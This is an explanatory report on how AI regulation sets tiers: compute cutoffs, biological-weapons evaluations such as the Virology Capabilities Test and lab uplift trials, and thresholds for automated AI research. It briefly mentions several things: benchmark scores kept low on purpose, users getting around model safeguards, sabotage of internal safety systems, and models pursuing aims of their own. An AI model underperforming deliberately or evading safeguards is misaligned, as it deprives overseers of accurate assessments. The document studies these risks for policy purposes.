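The capability that a fixed amount of compute can produce rises over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, the performance that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 takes 10²⁵/gᵗ after t years. If g is 3, the requirement in 2026 is 10²⁵/27, or about 3.7 × 10²³. If g is 6, it is 10²⁵/216, or about 4.6 × 10²², which is below even the EU's cutoff for counting as a general-purpose model.

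Computing also gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. If 10²⁵ FLOP cost $7 million in 2023, the computing needed for the same performance in 2026 would cost about $105,000 at the slower rate of progress and about $13,000 at the faster one, amounts that many more people can afford.

Both rates are assumptions. Erben and colleagues say that measuring efficiency gains at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. The calculation also treats performance as a single quantity. Compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than performance on any one of them, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or slower than the formula implies.

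The compute used for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year. To keep pace with them, a cutoff of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in 2023 would have had to rise to between 6.4 × 10²⁶ and 1.25 × 10²⁷ by 2026. To keep covering every model as capable as those of 2023, it would have had to fall to 3.7 × 10²³ or lower. These cutoffs differ by a factor of at least 1,700, so no single cutoff can serve both purposes.

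Whether a regulator should raise or lower the cutoff therefore depends on the cutoff's purpose. A regulator that wants early warning of new abilities should raise it as frontier models use more compute. One that wants to control a known dangerous ability has to lower it as smaller models gain that ability, unless society has meanwhile developed defences. Lowering the cutoff would also cover many older models that nobody considers dangerous.

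### Compute after training, and distillation

A model's performance also depends on inference compute, the computing it uses to answer a request. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, in their Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, and it does better on many tasks when it has more time. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

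A training cutoff applies to a model in the same way whether it answers in two seconds or works for an hour. Erben and colleagues accept this because the companies and people who use a model usually decide how long it runs, and the cutoff is aimed at developers. They would count inference compute only where it forms part of training. This is a reasonable way to assign duties, but it means a developer's compute figure cannot show what a well-funded attacker could get from the model.

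Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", weakens the link further. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, producing its outputs takes another 10²⁴, and training the student on them takes 2 × 10²⁴. Under the approach that Erben and colleagues propose, the student's total is at most 3 × 10²⁴, well below the EU cutoff, although much of its ability comes from a model above it. Counting the teacher's full training compute would solve this problem, but it would also put a weak student in the same tier as its teacher.

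Merging models raises a similar question. If a developer merges ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the result could count as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would use the figure for the largest component, because merging mostly pools existing abilities. They concede that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute.

They also suggest checking developers' compute figures against benchmark scores and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. But a distilled model could look suspicious even if its developer had reported every operation honestly.

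### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. As in Koessler's paper on risk thresholds, compute would serve only as a first filter, and the safeguards a model needs would depend on its test results. Regulators could require some precautions from the start, as long as developers could drop any that proved unnecessary.

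The EU rule largely fits this approach, since the duties above 10²⁵ FLOP are mostly assessment and reporting, and developers choose safeguards based on the risks they find.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, also argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be expensive, and that most of the tests would be on models that plainly lack them. Large companies could afford this more easily than start-ups. Filtering models by training compute avoids most of that testing, whereas measures such as the number of users become available only after release.

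Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models, objects that training compute is not a reliable measure of a model's capability, or capability of its risk. Better data, new model designs and fine-tuning can all improve a model without a matching increase in compute. The risk also depends on where people use the model and how its developer has made it safe. Cohere also argued in July 2024 that existing models were unlikely to reach the cutoffs, so regulators would concentrate on hypothetical future systems and neglect the harm current ones were already doing.

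Some of Cohere's evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count rather than training compute. Cohere points out that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23, also with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. But by the formula above, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 0.4 trillion tokens takes only 4.2 × 10²³. Comparisons between models from different years also mix the effect of compute with that of better methods.

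Cohere's claim about existing models did not hold up for the EU either, because Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in the same month, trained with nearly four times the compute of the EU's cutoff. The broader complaint about present harm is sound, however. The Transformer article concedes that compute cutoffs are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias and non-consensual sexual images, which small models can also cause. It argues that other rules should deal with these problems, and that the cutoffs are for dangerous abilities that do not yet exist and will probably appear first in the largest models.

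That reply was stronger before o1. If reinforcement learning or longer reasoning can produce new abilities, those abilities may appear first in a model below the cutoff. The article suggests either counting those kinds of compute too or covering any model that matches the capabilities of models above the cutoff, and describes the second option as "a bit of a fudge". That option also loses much of the cutoff's original advantage, because nobody can tell whether a model is equally capable until it exists. The EU's power to designate smaller models has the same drawback.

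### Regulating companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a law that applies to large AI developers as companies, whatever the size of a particular model. The law might cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. They draw on American financial regulation, where supervisors oversee a whole firm because its products change too fast for product-by-product rules.

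They argue partly that training compute is hard to define. They ask whether a developer should count a failed run twice after restarting it from an earlier point, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. They also imagine a developer using a covered model to help discover a more efficient design, then using that design to train a model below the cutoff. Each question has several defensible answers, so states could choose different ones, and companies would have a reason to favour whichever kept their models out of scope.

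A company-based rule would also cover risks that do not come from a released model, such as the theft of a developer's research secrets or an employee sabotaging its internal safety systems. Regulators could examine how the company handles these risks alongside its model tests. A small but capable model such as o1-mini would receive the same supervision as the company's larger models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan say that nobody has yet devised a trigger based on a model's properties that would be a better proxy than compute. They accept that some duties should still concern particular models.

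Spending is also hard to measure. Erben and colleagues do not consider training cost a better alternative to compute, partly because it is unclear whether to include salaries and experiments, and the same question would arise for a company's research budget. The larger weakness is that a small company could build a dangerous model by distilling or modifying a large one, perhaps for very little money at the prices worked out above. A rule for large companies would not cover this case, although a high compute cutoff probably would not either.

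SB 53, RAISE and the federal draft already combine the two approaches. A developer is covered if it trains a model with enough compute, and its revenue helps determine its duties. None goes as far as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, because all three leave out rich companies that have never trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Whether Europe will raise its cutoff

Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its cutoff to 10²⁶, because 10²⁵ would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the cutoff to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the compute used for the largest models keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, a tenfold increase would offset only about a year and a half of growth, so they also recommend reviewing the cutoff twice a year. Heim co-wrote this study too, so it is not independent support for his earlier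 paper.

Projections based on data from the research institute Epoch AI estimated how many models would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across the three dates, the uncertainty ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models (European Commission, *Article 52*), and a complete list would replace these projections with a count.

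The number of models that pass the cutoff matters because people have to assess them. The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If 100 models passed the cutoff, each staff member would have nearly three to evaluate, whereas 20 models would leave almost two staff members for each.

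Erben and colleagues also considered replacing the number with something else:

- A moving cutoff could sit at one-tenth of the largest known training run. It would keep up with the frontier automatically, but companies would find it harder to plan, and a leading developer could shift the line by choosing what to disclose.
- A cutoff on training cost would be easier for the public to understand. It would need adjusting for falling hardware prices as well as better algorithms, and accountants would have to agree on what to include.
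- A cutoff on benchmark scores would measure capability directly, as the US government has since tried to do with a classified cyber benchmark. But scores arrive only after training, vary with the prompts, and may be low because the developer wants them to be.

Combining many benchmarks into one score would make the last option less sensitive to any single test, but the score would still come too late for a decision about training. Erben and colleagues prefer to keep the compute cutoff and have a permanent expert body adjust it as evidence comes in. This seems the best option for a first filter, provided the body also looks for capable models below the cutoff.

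In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (July 2025), Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher cutoff to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has often warned about catastrophic risks from AI, also supported a revision, together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. A government that wants to spare local firms and a scientist who wants regulators to focus on the most dangerous models could easily disagree about the next increase, even if both support changing the cutoff now.

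The Commission can change the cutoff through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to one. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not suspend or defer those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

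## The Virology Capabilities Test and biological-weapons tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI also have tiers for models that could help people make biological weapons. Unlike compute cutoffs, these tiers depend partly on biology tests. One of the most common is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published in 2025. It measures how well a person or an AI model can work out why an experiment with viruses went wrong.

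The VCT is a good case for checking how benchmark scores relate to real-world harm, because there is evidence on both risk and practical use. Experts have estimated how much an AI reaching a particular score would raise the risk of an epidemic, and a laboratory trial has measured whether AI models from the same period help beginners do practical work.

### What the test asks and how models score

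Experiments with viruses often fail, and researchers can't always find the fix in a textbook. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which leave out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The questions are also meant to be relevant to real laboratory work and impossible to answer by searching the internet, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg's 2025 analysis for Epoch AI. Many questions include images, and many draw on tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and seldom write down.

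Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the test-taker must select every true one and no false ones. With five statements there are 32 possible selections, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. Ho and Berg note that models find this format harder than ordinary multiple choice or writing out an answer. A score of 40% therefore shows much more ability than the same score would on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

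| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists | 22.1% |
| Novices with AI models of 2025 | 27.7% |
| OpenAI's o3, spring 2025 | 43.8% |
| Leading models, spring 2026 | 55–61% |

About three dozen experts answered portions of the test in their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. A virologist at work could take longer, consult colleagues or repeat the experiment, so their score of 22.1% probably understates what experts can do in practice. Ho and Berg also say that some questions are so specialised that they reach the limits of expert consensus. Some answers marked wrong may therefore reflect disagreement among virologists.

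The figures for novices come from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the company Scale AI and SecureBio. (An "LLM", or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) For the written tests, the team recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, who alternated between working with AI models and without them. Access to the models raised their VCT score more than fivefold, to above the expert average. Ten people is a very small sample, although each answered many questions. On most of the biology tests with comparable data, the best model scored higher alone than when a novice used it.

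Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the scores for 2026 and describes the test as having 322 questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 279, perhaps because it uses a different version. Beam's developer left out the 172 questions that need images. With the remaining 107, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points, so two equally capable models could easily score five points apart. A tier cutoff based on the text-only version would have to allow for differences of that size.

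### A forecast tied to a score

Neither Magic nor xAI has shown how much harm to expect from a model that reaches its cutoff. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) tried to link several biological abilities, including performance on the VCT, to expected harm. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

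The median expert in the survey gave a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Respondents then considered 13 scenarios in which tests in early 2026 showed that AI had gained some ability. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. Several other abilities raised it by similar amounts, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. An extra 1.2 percentage points of risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

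Most participants thought AI would reach the top team's level only after 2030, but Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had done so by April 2025. The institute, which ran the survey, made that comparison together with SecureBio. Hindustan Times instead describes scores of 55% to 61%, well above o3's 43.8%, as on a par with teams of top virologists. The two comparisons may have used different questions. On either account, AI reached that level by spring 2026.

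Taken literally, the forecast now implies a yearly risk of 1.5%. But a conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of the ability it is conditioned on. A forecaster who expected this result in the 2030s had to imagine AI advancing much faster than they believed it was. Faster progress could raise the risk in many ways unrelated to troubleshooting experiments.

A later survey gives a further reason for caution. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after o3 had reached the level. They asked about the probability of a slightly broader harm in 2028, an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was again 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The two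 surveys questioned different mixes of people, so the comparison is imperfect, but the later forecasts didn't reflect a fivefold rise in risk.

Williams and colleagues also asked experts about safeguards, but in a different scenario, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk in that scenario at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of made-to-order genetic material to screen customers and orders. This suggests that experts expect these safeguards to remove most of the added risk, but it doesn't show that they would lower the 1.5% attached to the VCT to 0.4%.

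That estimate assumes the safeguards work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Some may have had trouble without mentioning it, and companies have since strengthened their safeguards. Screening by sellers would still help if a model's safeguards failed, because a would-be attacker needs materials as well as advice.

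### Beginners in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help people with physical laboratory work. Most of the team belonged to Active Site, a nonprofit. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

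Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory without instructions and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these tasks model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

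Four of the 77 novices with AI completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Parry and colleagues had collected predictions before the results were known. Most forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do, and the median forecasts had the group with AI doing clearly better.

| | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
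| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial is good evidence against a large absolute effect in this setting. If 27% of the AI group had been able to finish, about 21 people should have done so, but only four did. The trial is much weaker evidence about the relative effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of 2.25 implied by the median forecasts. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. With two more successes, the AI group's success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than that of the group without AI.

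The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The actual rates were lower, and at those rates a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. They added this analysis after the main results were uninformative, so it deserves less weight than the test they had registered in advance.

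Other measures also favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Someone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so these 21 results are not independent evidence.

In mid-2025, AI gave novices a much smaller advantage in the laboratory than on the written test. Novices with AI did more than five times as well as other novices on the VCT, while the upper end of the interval for a typical laboratory task was only 2.62 times. Participants in both studies could use o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a difference between generations of models can't explain much of the gap.

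The trial could overstate or understate a real attacker's chances of success. It supplied the laboratory and materials, divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, which made success easier. But a determined attacker might work longer than eight weeks or put more effort into learning to use the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, especially as models and users improve.

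Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat in 2026 in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, and the median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in a laboratory is much closer to real harm than a test score is, yet this estimate was less than half the 1.5% given for the VCT in the first survey. This again suggests that the 1.5% reflected more than skill at troubleshooting.

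### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The trial's result has two main explanations. The participants may have lacked manual skill, which a newer model's written advice would do little to fix. Or the models may have given them bad advice, in which case the advantage of using a model should grow as models improve.

Hong and colleagues found that participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. The models often gave wrong answers when participants had to plan the DNA assembly. Experts wrote the questions on tests such as the VCT and included the relevant details, whereas a beginner has to know what to ask and recognise when the answer is wrong.

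In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American think tank, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a closer look at the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. The paper examined a planning step in the DNA task that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

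Many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 29 people began their final attempt with a plan that could have worked. If all 12 successes came from that group, 41% of it succeeded. Bad plans account for a large part of the failures, though some people without a workable plan would have failed in the lab anyway, and those who planned well may have been more able in general.

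Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. This suggests that a new trial could find more uplift, but the finding doesn't replace a trial, because participants would still have to carry out the improved advice themselves.

The planning errors also show a limit of the VCT. The models in the trial included o3, which had scored about twice the expert average on it, yet they often failed at a step that required analysing genetic sequences rather than troubleshooting an experiment. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio speaker says the organisation designs each of its tests to measure one specific capability, as part of a larger suite. A cutoff based on only one of these tests would miss weaknesses that the others are designed to find.

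Some of the studies share contributors, so they are not fully independent. Luca Righetti co-authored both the 2025 forecast and the laboratory trial. SecureBio created the VCT, helped Zhang and colleagues study it, and worked on the reanalysis, which makes SecureBio's tests look more relevant to real harm than the original trial did. This overlap is a reason for other groups to repeat the work, although the notebooks themselves are strong evidence that many plans were wrong.

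Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what a repeat with 2026 models would find. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, rising to 11% in 2030. The forecasters made these predictions before the reanalysis appeared. They had earlier overestimated the laboratory results, but experts had underestimated progress on the VCT by years, so it is hard to tell whether the new forecasts are too high or too low.

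Trained biologists may gain more from AI models than beginners do. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that people with PhD-level expertise planned complex virology experiments much faster and better with its Mythos and Opus models than with the internet alone. But every plan contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail, and the evaluators found that the models tended to encourage unworkable ideas. Experts are better able than novices to notice such mistakes, so they may benefit sooner as the errors become rarer.

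### Why "cannot rule out" became the standard

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The biological threshold for ASL-3 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 had reached this threshold. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4, although it had been possible for earlier models.

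OpenAI's "High" tier for biology covers roughly the same ability. Ho and Berg interpret both tiers as covering models that give useful help to people with few resources and a moderate science background. Each company also has a higher tier, which OpenAI calls "Critical", for models that meaningfully help well-resourced experts. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all increased their precautions by the end of 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

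Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, including the VCT and a trial in which people used the model to plan how to acquire a weapon. OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini, including an unpublished test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and a version of a public test in which the model has to find errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI did not state what score on any of them would indicate significant risk.

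Anthropic did set a number for its planning trial, but Ho and Berg found it hard to interpret. People with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement. If c is the score without AI and u is the score with it, Anthropic's second way of stating the threshold appears to be

(u − c)/u = 0.8, which gives u = 5c.

With c at 25%, u would have to be 125%, so no model could reach the threshold unless the scoring allowed more than 100%. Anthropic did not publish the scoring guide, so outsiders can't tell whether scores could go that high. A company that waited for such a result before adding safeguards might never add them.

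The law also makes it hard to prove that a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The most direct experiment would have people build a weapon's components with the model's help, which would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Developers therefore have to rely on harmless substitutes and written tests. These are mainly useful for ruling out the capability, so if a model does well on them, its developer has to decide without proof whether to treat it as dangerous.

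The size of the possible loss is a strong reason to lean towards safeguards. Suppose an epidemic kills 100,000 people and each death counts as a loss of $10 million, for a total of $1 trillion. If safeguards cost $100 million a year and prevent half of the harm, then by the formula p > C/(eL) they are worth their cost once the model adds more than 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk. The 1.2-point increase in the expert survey is 60 times as large, but it covers all AI models together, so a single company's share would be smaller. A quarter of the later forecasters put the whole risk at 0.005% or lower, and anyone who shares that estimate would reject the safeguards at that price.

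The "cannot rule out" standard is flawed because it depends on how hard the available tests are. A model can enter the tier because it has become more dangerous or because the tests have become too easy. Once several companies have invoked the standard, tier membership is also little help in judging which of their models poses the greatest risk. The standard can justify adding protections, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

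Anthropic's report on Opus 4 called the VCT saturated because the model had exceeded the expert average. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8% and later models have scored much higher. Once a model exceeds the expert average, the test can no longer rule out expert-level answers, but it is still the best available way to compare a model that narrowly beats virologists with one that beats them by a wide margin.

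### The argument for harder tests

Ho and Berg reviewed how eight AI companies tested for biological risk. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg consider the VCT by far the most informative of the three question sets that companies used most. Of the other two, one asks textbook-like questions, and part of the second asks models to find errors inserted into published instructions, although an attacker could look up the correct version. Models already scored close to the maximum on both.

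Companies published too little about most of the remaining evaluations for outsiders to judge them. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed scoring guide for planning a weapon could help an attacker. It is harder to justify leaving out the range of possible scores or how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. As of June 2025, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no evidence of running any biological evaluations, so the lack of published concern about their models does not show whether those models were safer than Anthropic's.

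People who doubt that AI will enable biological attacks usually argue that attackers would still need hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. The companies' tests barely covered either. Ho and Berg think the objection about skill is somewhat overstated, because virologists do not seem to rank manual skill above other bottlenecks. They add that many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the tests were not strong evidence that AI lets amateurs build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in activating ASL-3.

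Luca Righetti argues for more demanding evidence in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an article that predates the laboratory trial. He points out that passing a rule-out test proves little, and that companies make the tests harder only bit by bit, as models pass the old ones. He considers this risky because models improve quickly, and a developer could find that its last reassuring test has become useless just when it must decide whether to release a model.

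Laboratory trials are one kind of harder test, but Righetti concedes that even a positive result would leave room for doubt, because a model might help someone with professional equipment but do little for someone working in a garage. The Active Site trial's negative result later left room for doubt too. Righetti says the few novices who did produce a virus should not be dismissed.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* raises the opposite worry, that companies' thresholds for concern are becoming too high. Some virologists, who have the skill to do serious damage, would score below today's best models and might count as "not concerning enough". This is a fair warning against raising a cutoff simply because models have passed it. But a score that is worrying in a virologist need not be the right cutoff for a model, because the virologist also has hands-on skill,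 a laboratory and years of practice, while the model supplies only answers.

The two concerns are compatible if harder tests add information without postponing safeguards. A company could apply basic protections once a model matches experts on the VCT, then use laboratory trials to decide whether to strengthen or relax them. The company would not have to wait for proof that may never come, and it could correct a false alarm. The main difficulty is that laboratory trials are slow compared with model releases. Active Site took six months to publish its results, and in that time developers released four new frontier models with better biological abilities.

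### What years without an epidemic can show

The absence of an AI-assisted epidemic is very weak evidence that the risk is small, because such an event would be rare anyway. The expert survey's two figures for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic are 0.3% and 1.5%. The probability of n years without one is 0.997ⁿ at the lower figure and 0.985ⁿ at the higher.

Each quiet year therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. Someone who starts out undecided between the two would need the following number of quiet years to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1:

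n = ln 20 / ln(0.997/0.985) ≈ 247.

After ten quiet years the odds would be only about 1.13 to 1. The calculation also assumes that each risk stays constant, which is unrealistic for technology that changes every few months.

A single epidemic would be more informative. It is five times as likely in any year under the higher estimate, so it would multiply the odds in favor of that estimate by five. But investigators would first have to establish that people had caused it. Even a confirmed case would not show that a model had contributed, because the later survey also counted accidental leaks, which could happen without AI.

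Less severe outbreaks could provide evidence sooner. If they were ten times as common under both estimates, with yearly risks of 3% and 15%, about 23 years without one would be enough to tell the estimates apart. That is still far too long to wait before deciding whether to release a model. A laboratory trial takes months, and one the size of Active Site's would very probably detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 25%.

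## Coding benchmarks, time horizons and the tier for automated AI research

AI companies also have a tier for automated AI research, a danger that is much harder to observe than an epidemic. If AI systems take over the work of building better AI, progress could become too fast for people to check. In the Claude Opus 4 system card (a report on the model's tests), Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that such an acceleration might make its current ways of assessing and reducing risk unworkable. Anthropic also treats skill at AI research as an early sign that a model could do other kinds of research with little human help.

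### How Anthropic and OpenAI define the tier

The Opus 4 system card describes three levels. The lowest, a checkpoint, is the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The middle level is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The highest is the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. By the time a model reaches the middle level, Anthropic must have strong protections against theft and must argue in detail that it has reduced the risk from models pursuing aims of their own. The company says there is no clear point at which the danger becomes serious.

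OpenAI's "Critical" tier for AI self-improvement covers fully automated AI research. A model reaches this tier if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months running. The lower "High" tier covers a model that helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would.

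None of these definitions contains a benchmark score. Each company has to decide which measurements would show that a model fits the description.

### From a coding cutoff to a staff survey

For its checkpoint, Anthropic used a cutoff on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software projects. A model receives the report and the code and writes a fix, which must pass tests that the model can't see. To reach the cutoff, a model had to solve more than half of the tasks that would take an engineer over an hour, averaged over ten attempts. Like Magic's cutoff on programming problems, this one measured software skill, which is only part of research.

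Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of 42 tasks (40%). According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of 45 (47%) in November 2025. It needed two more to pass the cutoff. If the 45 tasks are independent, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so a different selection of equally hard tasks could easily have put the model over the cutoff.

Anthropic built harder tests for the middle level, and Opus 4.5 passed most of the cutoffs in the first set. When asked to speed up low-level code, it exceeded the 100-fold cutoff on average and reached 252-fold in its best run. It also sped up the training of a small language model 16.5-fold, against a cutoff of fourfold. A second set consisted of scaled-down research projects. Anthropic was confident that a model scoring below 0.6 on this set could not replace an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.5 scored 0.604.

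These were rule-out tests, so passing them did not show that the model could do a researcher's job. For further evidence, Anthropic asked 18 employees, most of them among the heaviest users of its coding tool, to spend more than two hours trying Opus 4.5 on their own work. The company would rule out the middle level if fewer than half thought the model could replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of their own productivity with it was below three times normal.

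None of the 18 thought the model had reached the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. They found it excellent at well-specified tasks but said it lacked a human colleague's grasp of the overall goal. The median estimate was a 100% gain in productivity, or twice the normal output. The mean gain was 220%, or 3.2 times the normal output, so Anthropic could not have ruled out the threshold from the survey if it had used the mean. A few extreme answers affect a median less than a mean, but AI progress may depend heavily on the few researchers who gain most.

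The survey became more important with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The automated tests were saturating by then, and Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 employees and qualitative impressions of the model. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also gave METR some results from its internal monitoring for signs of faster AI research, in a confidential document that other outsiders can't check.

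### Flawed tests and remembered answers

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having expert software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

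In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI audited only problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But OpenAI still found 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every flawed one would score at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left at most about three points for measuring honest progress.

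Models can also score too high, because the problems and their solutions are public and have entered training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. OpenAI also used one of its models to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions.

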